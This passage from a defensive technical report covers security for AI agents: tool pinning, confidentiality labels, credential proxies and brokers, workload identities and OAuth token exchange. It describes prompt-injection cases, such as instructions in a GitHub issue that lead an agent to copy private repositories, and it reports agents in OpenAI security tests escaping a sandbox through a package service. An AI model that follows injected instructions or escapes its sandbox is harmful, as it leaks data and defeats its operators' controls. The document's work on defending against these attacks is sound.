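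Their remedy, germline execution, starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, trusted software makes disposable copies of this process and gives each copy only the data that its destination may see. Hidden code can still run, but it cannot disclose any other data. Aun and colleagues detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, compared with 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the alternatives. A call that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool each time.

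The guarantee assumes that the copies are isolated and that the clean process holds no data. It doesn't cover leaks through timing or any harm other than disclosure. For example, a malicious Kubernetes adapter could still restart the wrong service, because the command would go to a permitted destination and contain no secret.

### Tools that change after approval

An adapter may behave differently after an engineer has reviewed it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since its approval. The protocol already had notices of changes, and a July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires servers to state how long a client may treat a list of tools as fresh. Both measures help an honest server keep its clients up to date, but neither would expose a server that changed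 its tools without announcing it.

Pinning closes part of this gap. When an engineer approves a tool, Podala Narasimha's controller stores a hash of its description and argument list. If the hash later differs, the controller rejects or quarantines the server until somebody reviews it. An attacker who can edit the description can inject instructions, because the model reads it. The controller also refuses tools whose names are easily confused with those of other tools.

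Pinning can reduce availability. If the supplier corrects a typo in the restart tool's description, the controller may withdraw the tool during an outage, when a tired engineer is tempted to approve the new version without reading it. Reviewing updates before installing them is better, because mismatches in production are then rare and worth investigating.

The code can also change while the description stays the same. Kim and Kang tested two releases of DBHub, a database adapter, whose relevant descriptions were identical. The older one changed the database even in read-only mode, while the newer one refused the same call in all five runs. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) therefore proposes also hashing the tool's code and dependencies, recomputing the hashes at every call and aborting if they don't match. This works only for adapters that the company runs itself, because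 it can't inspect the code that answers its calls when a supplier runs the adapter.

For adapters inside the cluster, Podala Narasimha requires container images from a registry that the company controls. The deployment names each image by its digest, a hash of the contents, and the cluster checks a signature before it starts the image. The digest fixes which bytes run and the signature proves who published them, but neither shows what the code does. The leaking tool that Aun and colleagues built had a valid signature. They also cite the XZ backdoor, in which a maintainer's signed release of a compression library contained hidden code.

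An internal registry is still useful because it gives the company one place to inspect an image before use and to withdraw it afterwards. Withdrawal is easy to neglect. For example, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a working system that admits a tool server only with a verified clearance and a list of permitted tools, but leaves revoking individual clearances to future work.

An adapter's version can also change while a call is waiting for approval. Kim and Kang had a model request new repositories under version 1.4 of the GitHub adapter, then held the requests while Kubernetes replaced all four copies of the adapter with version 1.3. Every held request for a private repository became a request for a public one, although its text hadn't changed.

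Refusing to run a held call on any other version of the adapter prevents this but also stops calls that the update wouldn't affect. In a test with six held calls, three of which would have become public, exact pinning stopped all six. Kim and Kang's own system, which analyses the replacement's source code for each call, completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. The test was very small, and the analysis needs a reviewed profile of each operation it covers. A restart is easy to approve again, so the company could include the adapter's image digest in the approved request and ask the engineer again if the digest changes.

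### SAMOS and the assumption of honest tools

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, a tool controller designed to stop agents from leaking private data. A developer or administrator gives each tool one "high" or "low" confidentiality label for what it reads and another for where it writes. Optional labels list the network addresses, files, environment variables, programs and software libraries that the tool needs. SAMOS keeps a confidentiality level for the whole session and updates it after each call.

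The thesis applies this to a known weakness in agents that use GitHub's adapter. An attacker leaves instructions in an issue in a public repository, telling the agent to copy information from the owner's private repositories. Reading the issue marks the session as public, so SAMOS blocks the agent when it tries to open a private repository.

Labelling tools is much less work than labelling every document, but a single label doesn't suit some tools, such as one that reads both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the confidentiality of each result or splitting it into one tool for public files and another for private ones. Splitting the tool makes the policy easier to analyse, while having it report confidentiality makes SAMOS rely even more on the tool.

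That reliance is the main weakness of the design, because the thesis assumes that tools behave correctly and don't try to leak anything. Suppose an administrator labels the log adapter "low" in good faith, and one day it returns a password. The session stays low, so SAMOS doesn't stop the agent from pasting the password into a public issue. Shi and colleagues studied ordinary tool descriptions rather than SAMOS labels, but their figure of nearly 10% suggests that hand-written claims about tools need checking.

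The labels also describe only confidentiality. The payment log is confidential, but customers write parts of it. A "high" label protects the log's contents from disclosure but doesn't show that the text is untrustworthy, so an injected sentence could still trigger a needless restart. The thesis supports SAMOS with one case study and reports no error rates, so it is unclear how often the labels would block legitimate work.

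Ntousakis recognises elsewhere in the thesis that tools can be malicious, and proposes turning the optional labels into restrictions on the tool's container. A tool labelled as needing no network then gets no network, so a false label only breaks the tool. The Model Context Protocol has its own labels, such as "read-only", which its blog calls hints. Clients must not trust these labels unless they trust the server, and should treat a tool without labels as potentially destructive. A company can safely let any label tighten its rules, but should check the label or the adapter's code before letting a label loosen them.

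### Services the agent is allowed to contact

The sandbox may need to reach services that people don't usually think of as tools, such as a package server. These services often have network connections and rights that the sandbox lacks. If one is faulty, code in the sandbox can trick it into misusing that access, which makes the service a confused deputy. A rule that the sandbox can't reach the internet therefore depends on every service the sandbox can contact, so these services belong in the trusted computing base for that rule.

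OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in the company's internal security tests escaped their sandbox through an internal package service it could contact, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since built network controls intended to prevent the compromise of one supporting service from being enough by itself to give access to the internet or other internal networks.

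The operations agent's scripts mostly search logs, so the company could install the packages they need in the sandbox image and remove the package service. If the scripts need new packages, the company can split the service into two programs. One downloads packages from the internet and checks them, but accepts no requests from the sandbox. The other gives the sandbox read-only access to the stored files and has no route to the internet, so an attacker who takes it over gains little more than the packages.

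Podala Narasimha's sample network policy lets agent pods look up any host name. Name servers, which turn host names into network addresses, normally forward queries about outside names, and the names themselves can carry data. Information could therefore leave through lookups even if the policy blocked every other outside connection. Limiting lookups to the few names the agent needs would mostly close that route.

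## Keeping credentials outside the agent

An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to show that it may use a service. It is usually a bearer credential, which means the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. An attacker who takes over an agent that holds a key can copy the key and use it from another computer. One or two DNS lookups can carry the key out of a sandbox, because a host name can hold about 250 characters. If the agent holds no key, the attacker can still misuse the agent's access, but only through the agent.

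The operations agent depends on several secrets. The Kubernetes adapter needs a token for the API server, the Git adapter needs one for the Git server, and the agent loop needs a key for the company that hosts the model. Suppose the agent's scripts also have to check whether the card processor, the outside company that charges customers' cards, is declining payments. The key for the processor's web API allows both looking up payments and refunding them.

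The company could give the agent the use of that key in four ways:

| Arrangement | What the agent holds | What an attacker who controls the agent gains | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret in the prompt, an environment variable or a file | The key | Everything the key allows, from any computer | Until somebody revokes the key |
| A short-lived, limited token | The token | Everything the token allows, usually from any computer | Until the token expires, or longer if the agent keeps getting new ones |
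| A proxy that adds the secret to outgoing requests | A placeholder | Any request that the proxy agrees to authenticate | While the attacker controls the agent |
| A broker that performs the operation | A handle | The operations that the handle covers | While the attacker controls the agent and the handle is valid |

Ending the attacker's access doesn't undo what the attacker already did. If a compromised agent sends a refund through the proxy at two o'clock, shutting the agent down at three doesn't recover the money.

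### Secrets that the agent can read

The prompt is the worst place for a key because other software copies the key from there. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces a pasted key into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. These stores are designed to keep and retrieve text, so deleting the original message does not remove the copies. If an outside company hosts the model, that company also receives the key.

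Putting the key in an environment variable or a file is a little better, since it stays out of the model's input until something reads it. Kubernetes can pass a stored secret to a pod in either form, which also keeps the key out of the container image. But a script that the agent writes can normally read the environment and files of the container it runs in. TahawulTech's *GitHub tokens at risk as AI coding agent flaw exposed* reports that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust could retrieve GitHub tokens from the environment in which OpenAI's Codex agent ran its tasks. Daytona (2026), which rents out sandboxes for agents, told customers in April to replace their API keys if they had used them with sandboxes that allowed administrator rights. In both cases, the secret was not reliably separated from the code in the sandbox.

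Attackers can use a copied key almost immediately. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which two Stony Brook University researchers published 300 container images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, bots took a median of 51 seconds to try a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The fastest took 7.86 seconds, and bots had tried every AWS key within 15 minutes. Bots constantly search the public registry that held these images, so a thief might take longer to use a key stolen from a private agent.

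Keys for AI models were misused more slowly. Somebody tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication, but they then went unused for weeks. About a month after the last image appeared, someone made 143 requests with one key within a day, which emptied its account. The researchers suspect that thieves sell tested keys, which stay idle until a buyer uses them.

### Tokens that expire

A token that lasts an hour would have been useless to someone who bought it a month later. It would have protected much less against the bots that tried AWS keys within a minute, because they would still have had most of the hour. Against automated theft, a token's permissions matter more than its lifetime. In the second round of the Stony Brook experiment, some OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys to run a model. For the card processor, the company would want a token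 that can look up payments but not refund them, if the processor offers one.

Expiry also does little against an attacker who still controls the agent. When the old token expires, the platform gives the agent a new one, and the attacker can copy that too.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, had a weakness of this sort. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports on work that BeyondTrust published in September. AgentCore includes a Code Interpreter, a sandbox where agents run code. A customer can attach a role to it, which gives it temporary credentials for other AWS services. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains that AgentCore supplies these credentials through a metadata service for the small virtual machine in which the code runs. AgentCore did not separate that code from the role's credentials.

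The flaws were in a helper function that installs software packages. The function could treat part of a package name as a command. AWS's first fix, in version 1.6.1, was incomplete, and version 1.18.1 completed it in July. Smith rates the severity of both flaws at 7.3 out of 10 under version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard scale, and 8.4 under version 4.0. AWS (2026) advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass model-generated text to the function.

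The final fix stops package names from running as commands but leaves the credentials where they were. A code interpreter is meant to run model-written code, so a script could presumably request the role's credentials even without a faulty function. It is safer to attach no role to the sandbox, or one whose rights the company would be willing to give an attacker. The operations agent's sandbox likewise needs no service-account token, because the agent's adapters make the calls to the cluster.

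### A proxy that adds the secret

With a proxy, a script in the sandbox can use the card processor's key without receiving it:

1. An administrator stores the key in the proxy, with rules about who may use it and for what. The sandbox gets a placeholder, a made-up string that no service accepts.
2. The script writes an ordinary web request to the processor and puts the placeholder where the key would go.
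3. The request goes to the proxy, because the sandbox's network rules allow no other route.
4. The proxy establishes which sandbox sent the request and checks the rules for that placeholder.
5. If the rules allow the request, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and sends the request to the processor.
6. The proxy returns the reply to the script. It should first remove any copy of the key, since some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

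The fourth step is harder than it looks when several agents share a machine. If the proxy accepted whatever name a request gave, the website team's agent could claim to be the operations agent and use the processor's key, making the proxy a confused deputy. Aegis OS, Zhao's (2026) system for running several coding agents on one machine, avoids this by giving each sandbox its own channel to the proxy. On macOS, the proxy opens a separate port for each sandbox, and the operating system lets the sandbox connect only to that port. The proxy identifies the caller by the port, so a false name in the request has no effect.

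On Linux, the sandbox has no network of its own and reaches the proxy through a local socket. That socket is visible to other sandboxes, so each connection must present a random token unique to its sandbox. The agent may be able to read this token, but it is much less useful to a thief than the processor's key because it works only from a place that can reach the socket, and only for requests that the proxy's rules allow.

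Encryption causes another difficulty, because the proxy has to read a request to check it and replace the placeholder, and most programs encrypt their web traffic all the way to the service. Zhao solves this with a temporary certificate authority that the sandbox trusts. The script's encrypted connection then ends at the proxy, which opens a second one to the processor. This puts the proxy in the trusted computing base for any rule about the data in those requests, as well as rules about the key.

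Kenney and colleagues, who all work for Corvic AI, tested the company's commercial version of this arrangement, Corvic Security Vault. The vault stores each outside service's address and secret in a record called a connector. The agent's code receives only the connector's name, and the vault adds the secret to requests for that address.

Two experiments on 27 September 2026 tested a connector for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service. Before each test, the result that would count as secure was written down. The code in the sandbox looked for credentials in its environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in its own prepared requests. It also called three services that repeat back whatever they receive, two unrelated APIs, and the addresses where two cloud platforms offer credentials to programs. All 16 tests gave the expected result. The GitHub call succeeded without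 the code holding the token, and none of the other services received it.

The successful GitHub call matters because a sandbox with no working network would also have leaked nothing. An early Linux benchmark by Zhao gave a similarly misleading result. Attempts to read stored credentials failed only because a set-up error had hidden the agents' working folders. Kenney and colleagues also report that their call to FRED failed because the connector put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but such a failure would leave an engineer without a working tool during an outage.

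The vendor's sixteen tests are a useful check that the product works as intended, but they can't show how often it would fail. Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects, in which a service sends the caller to another address, or what happens if an attacker takes over the approved service.

### Using a key without copying it

Hiding a key prevents an attacker from stealing it, but not from using it where it is. SSH, the protocol for remote login, has long had this problem. A developer can keep a private key on a laptop and let a remote machine connect to the program that signs with it. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる* reports Docker's explanation that the key file stays outside its agent sandboxes, but code inside a sandbox can sign with the key as long as the sandbox is running.

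The same is true of the card processor's key. If the proxy adds it to every request for the processor's address, a compromised operations agent can refund thousands of payments without ever seeing the key. The proxy therefore has to tie each use to a caller, a destination and an operation:

| What the rule fixes | The rule for the processor's key | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Only the operations agent's sandbox | The website team's agent looks up customers' payments |
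| Destination | Only the processor's API | The proxy sends the key to a stranger, who then has a copy |
| Operation | Only lookups of recent payments | The operations agent issues refunds |

Many services offer harmless and harmful operations at the same address, so limiting requests by destination isn't enough. Zhao's example is GitHub, where the address that serves a company's private repositories also accepts public posts. Aegis OS therefore ties each secret to an address, a method (such as reading or writing) and the beginning of a path. Because the same path can be written in several ways, it converts the path to a standard form before comparing it.

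Zhao tried ten attacks on these rules. Four sent the secret to other permitted addresses, four asked for forbidden operations at the right address, and two hid secrets in otherwise permitted requests. All ten succeeded with the rules off, and none succeeded with them on. Zhao designed both the system and the attacks, and acknowledges that the contrast is partly by design. The test shows that the rules work as intended, but not how well they would hold up against someone looking for gaps in them.

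An agent that may write comments in a repository can still put the company's source code in a comment. Aegis OS searches up to 64 KiB of each request's body for known secrets and common key formats, but Zhao notes that it can miss encoded text and can't recognise ordinary source code as confidential. Where possible, the rule for the processor's key should permit only reading and fix the form of each lookup so that the agent can't add its own text.

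### When Docker didn't enforce approved destinations

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines and adds their API keys through a proxy outside those machines. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a flaw that could send those keys to an attacker. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at Endor Labs, found the flaw, which concerned kits, packaged agent configurations that may come from third parties.

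When a developer approved a kit's use of a service, Docker recorded the addresses that could receive the key. According to Docker's description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the proxy didn't restrict the key to those addresses when it replaced the placeholder. On later runs, it checked only that the developer had approved the service. If the kit's supplier changed the destination in an update, the proxy could send the real key to the new address without asking the developer again.

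PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* lists 13 affected integrations, which shared code for handling credentials: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0, which Docker released on 30 November. Intruder rates the flaw as medium severity, with a CVSS 4.0 score of 5.6. An attack worked only if a developer had already approved the service and then started the changed kit, which partly explains the moderate score. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and PCQuest found no confirmation of widespread exploitation.

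The virtual machine worked as intended and the agent never held the key, but the result could be as bad as if the key had been in a file. An attacker who receives a key can use it from anywhere until somebody revokes it. Of the three rules for the processor's key, the one about destinations therefore needs the most care, because a mistake in it lets an attacker obtain the key. A mistake in the rules about the caller or the operation lets an attacker use the key without obtaining it.

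According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the logs didn't show that the proxy had added a key to a request. A developer checking them would have found only an ordinary permitted connection. For each request, a credential proxy should record which secret it used, for which caller and at which address, but not the secret itself.

Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations whenever the proxy adds a credential. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* that Docker now treats an approval with no recorded destination as missing. This is the safe default, because the developer has to approve the service again before the proxy will send anything.

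The tests of Corvic's vault wouldn't have found a flaw like this one, because they sent requests to unapproved addresses but never changed a connector's own address after somebody had approved it. An easy test to add would approve a test key for one address, change the configuration to name another, and check that the proxy refuses.

### A broker that performs the operation

A proxy receives a request the agent wrote and decides whether to add the key. A broker accepts a description of an operation, builds the request itself and returns the result. The Kubernetes adapter already handles restarts this way.

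Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker for web requests and SSH commands. They are university researchers in Hong Kong and Beijing who built and tested their own prototype. For a payment lookup, CapSeal's six stages would go like this:

1. The agent opens a session over a local socket. The operating system tells the broker which process is at the other end, so the broker doesn't have to believe what the agent says about itself.
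2. The agent asks for permission to use the processor's key. It specifies the method, the address, the path and the form of the request.
3. The broker compares this with its policy, then grants it, refuses it or requires further approval. If it grants the request, the agent receives a handle, which works only in this session, for a limited time and number of calls.
4. The agent sends the handle with the details of one lookup. The message also has a sequence number, a random value and the time, so that nobody can use a copy of it again.
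5. The broker checks the handle and then the address, size, headers and contents of the request. If everything matches, it adds the key, sends the request and removes any credentials from the reply.
6. The broker records the event in a log designed to reveal later changes.

The handle resembles the unforgeable ticket that Hardy recommended for the confused deputy, except that a copy is useless outside the session. The agent chooses what to request in the second stage, so only the policy in the third stage limits what it can do with the handle. If the policy allows every operation at the processor's address, the agent can also use the handle to issue refunds.

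For SSH, Jin and colleagues use a broker that logs in and runs commands for the agent. They decided against giving the agent a signing connection of the kind that Docker forwards, because its misuse is hard to limit. The broker accepts only approved machines, users and command patterns, and limits the number of arguments and the length of the output. It also checks the remote machine's key before proceeding, so that an attacker can't substitute another machine with the same name. However, existing tools that expect a forwarded connection need changes.

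The prototype's security tests used fixed prompts and scripts. Some prompts asked for the secret, while others asked for an operation outside the permitted scope:

| Measure | Two systems that give the agent the secret | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web API key disclosed | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key disclosed | 0% | 0% |
| Credential used outside its scope | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests completed | 100% | 100% |

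The first row supports the main claim, although this result is expected because the agent never had the key. In the third row, no system allowed any use outside the permitted scope, including the two without a broker, so the test found no advantage for CapSeal against the misuse of a hidden key. Its checks may still be useful, because the attacks may have been too weak to succeed against any system. A harder test would have to start with attacks that work on the other systems.

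A broker can add very little delay. In tests on connections to local servers, CapSeal added a median of 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

### What a hidden key can still do

Neither a proxy nor a broker reduces the rights of the key it holds. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a 1-to-5 scale. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connector with excessive rights from 20 to 15. These scores are the vendor's judgments, not measurements, but the order of the reductions makes sense. The vault removes the key from the agent's reach, but an injected instruction can still lead the agent to misuse a connector.

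The company should therefore ask the card processor for a key that can only look up payments, even if the broker already blocks refunds. An error in the broker's policy would then put some customer data at risk, but no money. If the processor issues only one kind of key, the broker's rules are the only protection against refunds, and the company should test them as carefully as its own payment code.

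A broker also collects many secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications. It advised those customers to replace their keys. CapSeal's broker also grants permissions, enforces them and records their use, so an attacker who takes it over gains control of those functions as well as the secrets. Jin and colleagues assume that no attacker has administrator rights on the broker's machine. Running separate brokers for the payment and website teams would limit the loss, and so would keeping the log on another machine.

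CapSeal's method of recognising its caller works only when the agent and the broker share an operating system. In a cluster they usually run in different pods, often on different nodes, which a local socket can't connect. The broker then needs some other proof of which agent is calling, one that a compromised agent can't pass to another program.

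## Identities for agents, adapters and tool controllers

In a cluster, the operations agent, tool controller, adapters and credential broker usually call one another over a network, so each has to verify who is calling. They can't rely on a name in the message, because a compromised agent can write any name, including the controller's. The platform started each program and has a record of which software it ran and where. It can use that record to give each running program a workload identity, with a credential that other components can check.

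Each component needs its own identity, because sharing one would undo separations that the design relies on:

| Component | Who checks its identity | What could happen if it shared one |
|---|---|---|
| Operations agent | Tool controller, credential broker | With the website team's agent: each agent gets the other's rights, and the log can't show which of them acted |
| Tool controller | Adapters | With the agent: the agent calls an adapter directly and skips the policy |
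| Kubernetes adapter | API server | With the log adapter: an error in the code that reads logs lets an attacker restart services |
| Sandbox | Nobody, if its scripts call no services | With the agent: any script can make calls as the agent |

Podala Narasimha gives each agent and each adapter its own service account and turns off the automatic token for sandboxes. Some sandboxed code has to call the API server, and *Sandbox with Kubernetes Service Account*, a guide from the open-source Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox, shows how to give each sandbox a separate account for this.

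A workload identity proves which program is calling, but an agent that an attacker has hijacked still has a genuine one.

### A service-account token from issue to check

Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains how a pod gets its credential. For the Kubernetes adapter, the process goes like this:

1. An engineer creates the adapter's pod and names its service account. If the engineer names none, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's account called "default".
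2. Kubernetes adds a small volume to the pod for the token, unless the pod or the account turns this off.
3. The kubelet, the program that manages pods on each node, requests a token for this pod from the API server and puts it in the volume.
4. The adapter reads the token and sends it with each request.
5. The API server checks the token, then looks up what the account may do.
6. The kubelet fetches a new token before the old one expires. The default lifetime is one hour.

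The token is a JSON Web Token, a short text that contains named fields, called claims, and a digital signature from the cluster. Changing a claim invalidates the signature.

| Claim | In the adapter's token | What the API server does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The Kubernetes adapter's service account | Finds the account's permissions |
| Audience | The API server | Rejects a token meant for another service |
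| Issue and expiry times | 14:00 and 15:00 | Rejects the token after 15:00 |
| Pod | The pod's name and unique identifier | Rejects the token if that pod is gone, even if a new pod has the same name |
| Node | The node's name and identifier | Nothing; the claim is there for information |

The pod claim means that the token works only while the pod exists. It doesn't limit where the token can be used, so a thief with a copy can use it from any computer that can reach the API server. Kubernetes has no specific mechanism for cancelling such a token early, but an engineer can delete the pod. The API server then refuses the token no later than a minute after the pod's recorded deletion time. Deleting the service account has the same effect, but it also cuts off every other pod that uses the account.

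The identity also belongs to the whole pod. By default, Kubernetes puts the token in every container, so if the agent loop and the adapter shared a pod, the agent could read the adapter's token and the API server couldn't distinguish their requests. The agent loop and the adapter need separate pods to have separate identities.

The tool controller can recognise the agent in the same way, using a token whose audience is the controller. It can send the token to the API server for review, which confirms that the pod still exists, or it can verify the signature and expiry time itself with the cluster's public key. Checking locally saves a request but doesn't detect that a pod has been deleted. If an attacker copies a token issued at 14:00 and an engineer deletes the agent's pod at 14:05, a controller that checks locally will accept the copy until it expires at 15:00. The extra request is worth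 making for a controller that guards production systems.

### Certificates from SPIFFE and SPIRE

A service that receives a bearer token could try to use it at another service, and the audience claim prevents this only if the other service checks the claim. Programs outside the cluster may have no reason to trust the cluster's signature. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for workload identities, helps with both problems, and SPIRE is software that issues these identities. The US standards agency NIST is considering SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agents, according to the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

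A SPIFFE identity is a structured name. For the operations agent, it could consist of the company's domain, the agent's namespace and its service account. When a program requests a certificate, SPIRE's component on the node uses information from the operating system and Kubernetes to identify the program's pod. SPIRE issues the certificate only if that pod matches a registered identity. This check, called attestation, doesn't rely on anything the program reports about itself.

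The certificate ties the identity to a public key. When the agent connects to the tool controller, each side presents its certificate and proves it has the matching private key by signing data from that connection. This is mutual TLS, a two-sided form of the encryption websites use. The private key never crosses the network, so the controller receives nothing it could use to pose as the agent.

An attacker who controls the agent can copy a private key from the agent's pod and use it until the certificate expires. The attacker can also relay another program's requests over the agent's connection, and no credential can prevent that. SPIRE is an identity provider, so it is part of the trusted computing base for every rule that depends on who is calling. For a single Kubernetes cluster, service-account tokens with the right audiences may be enough. Podala Narasimha suggests SPIFFE for identities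 that must work across several clusters or outside Kubernetes.

### Exchanging a service account for a cloud role

Suppose the company keeps old payment logs in a cloud provider's storage. The log adapter could hold a permanent storage key, but the large providers can accept its cluster identity instead. In outline:

1. The platform team records with the provider that the log adapter's service account may use a role that can read the archive.
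2. The adapter gets a service-account token whose audience is the provider's identity service.
3. The provider verifies the token and finds the recorded link between the account and the role.
4. The provider returns temporary credentials for that role.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer a version of this for their managed Kubernetes services. The company has no permanent key to store, and the provider's audit trail shows which role read the archive. But any code in the adapter's pod can request the same credentials. The credentials can also keep working after the cluster deletes the pod, because a provider that checks only a token's signature can't detect the deletion. The link between account and role needs protection too, because anyone who can edit it can widen the adapter's rights in the cloud.

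### The user as subject and the agent as actor

A workload identity doesn't show whom the agent is working for. Suppose a customer support clerk may ask the operations agent about the payment service but may not restart it. If the Kubernetes adapter checks only the agent's identity, the clerk can get the service restarted by asking the agent, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

Handing the agent the user's own login makes matters worse, since nobody can then tell which of them acted. NIST warned against this practice in August 2026, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access, has an extension called token exchange (RFC 8693) that can name both parties. When the engineer asks for a restart, it could work like this:

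1. The engineer logs in, and the login system gives the tool controller a token for the engineer.
2. The agent proposes the restart, and the controller verifies the agent's workload identity.
3. The controller sends proof of both identities to an authorization server, the program that issues OAuth tokens. It asks for a token that works only at the Kubernetes adapter and only for this restart.
4. The server returns a short-lived token with the engineer as subject ("sub") and the agent as actor ("act").
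5. The adapter checks the token and allows only what both the engineer and the agent may do.

The agent should never receive the engineer's original token, which it could use to act with all of the engineer's rights.

If *U* is the set of operations the user may perform and *A* is the set the agent may perform, the effective rights are the intersection, *U* ∩ *A*:

| Operation | Engineer | Clerk | Agent | Agent for the engineer | Agent for the clerk |
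|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See whether the payment pods are running | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the payment log | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restart the payment service | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restart the database | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Look up a customer's payments | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The token's scope, *S*, limits the agent's rights further. The agent has three rights when it acts for the engineer, but if the token's scope covers only a restart of the payment service, the agent can perform only that operation (*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *S*). The standard defines the token's fields but leaves the authorization server and the adapter to calculate this intersection. An adapter that reads only the subject would therefore give the agent rights that belong to the engineer alone.

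The drawback, shown in the last row, is that an engineer who wants to know whether the card processor is declining payments can't view payments through the agent, even though the agent has permission to view them. The company could add a tool that returns only the share of payments declined, and allow engineers to use it.

Some tasks start without a user. In Podala Narasimha's example, an alert about errors in a payment system starts the agent under a service's identity. The agent reads logs and proposes a restart, but the restart call carries an exchanged token only after an engineer has approved it. The alerting service therefore needs a few rights of its own, enough to investigate but not to change anything.

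Checking that both the engineer and the agent have permission for an action can't detect prompt injection. If a customer's log entry prompts the agent to perform a restart that both are allowed to perform, the check passes.

### Impersonation in Kubernetes

The API server's permission system doesn't calculate this intersection. Impersonation, an older feature of the server, lets a caller authenticate as itself and name another user in a header. If the caller has permission to impersonate that user, the server applies the user's permissions to the request and records both identities in its audit log. Podala Narasimha suggests using impersonation to make the API server enforce the limits of the person behind a request.

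Impersonation applies only the user's rights, *U*, instead of *U* ∩ *A*. If the Kubernetes adapter impersonates the engineer, the API server will let it restart the database, and only the tool controller and the adapter's own code could prevent the restart. A cluster rule for requests from agents' service accounts would not apply either, because the API server treats the request as the engineer's.

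The header isn't evidence that the engineer asked for anything, either, because a compromised adapter can name any user it is allowed to impersonate. Token exchange, by contrast, needs a genuine token from the user. An adapter that could impersonate anyone could act as a cluster administrator and control the whole cluster. Podala Narasimha therefore limits the permission to particular users or groups. A stricter option would be to let the adapter impersonate only a made-up user, such as "on-call engineer through agent", whose permissions are already the intersection. The adapter would then have to record the real engineer's name separately.

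### Token rules in the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol, the program that calls an adapter over the web can act as an OAuth client, and the adapter accepts tokens from an authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July revision, sets three rules about where a token may go:

- The client must name the adapter it wants to use when it requests a token.
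- The adapter must reject any token that the authorization server didn't issue for that adapter.
- The adapter must not pass the client's token on to another service. If it has to call one, it needs a separate token from that service's own authorization server.

Suppose an attacker compromises the log adapter, which receives the tool controller's token with each call. If the Git adapter accepted the same token, the attacker could use it to change the repository. The audience check prevents this. The ban on passing tokens through protects the service that the adapter calls. If the Git adapter forwarded the controller's token, the Git server would have to accept a token issued for another service, and it couldn't distinguish the adapter's calls from those of anyone who had stolen the token.

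The first rule, naming the adapter, helps only if the authorization server supports the feature and puts the name in the token. A company should test this by presenting one adapter's token to another and checking that the second refuses it.

The specification also covers clients that use several authorization servers. An attacker who controls one server could try to make the client send it a code or token issued by an honest server, so the client must validate the authorization response. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment can involve many parties across several organisations, which creates opportunities for such mix-ups.

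### Chains of agents

Suppose the company adds an incident agent that takes requests from staff and passes work to the operations agent. If the Kubernetes adapter can identify only its immediate caller, the operations agent, it can't distinguish a restart requested by the engineer from one requested by the clerk. The adapter then can't apply the original user's limits, the log doesn't record who started the request, and the company can't block one source without blocking the operations agent for everyone.

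Token exchange can record a chain by nesting one actor inside another, with the engineer as the subject, the operations agent as the current actor, and the incident agent as an earlier actor. But under RFC 8693, earlier actors are informational only, and recipients must not base access decisions on them. The authorization server therefore has to narrow the rights at every exchange. If the incident agent may only read, the token it obtains for the operations agent must also be read-only, even if the operations agent could do more for another caller.

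A chain can also go wrong when a component changes the request. *CONTINUITY*, published in September 2026 by the two founders of the security company ZAST.AI, gives the example of a gateway that approves a payment to a merchant identified by a short name. An adapter then replaces the name with a bank account number and signs the result. If the adapter substitutes an attacker's account, its signature is still valid, because a signature shows who produced a message but not whether they had the right to produce it.

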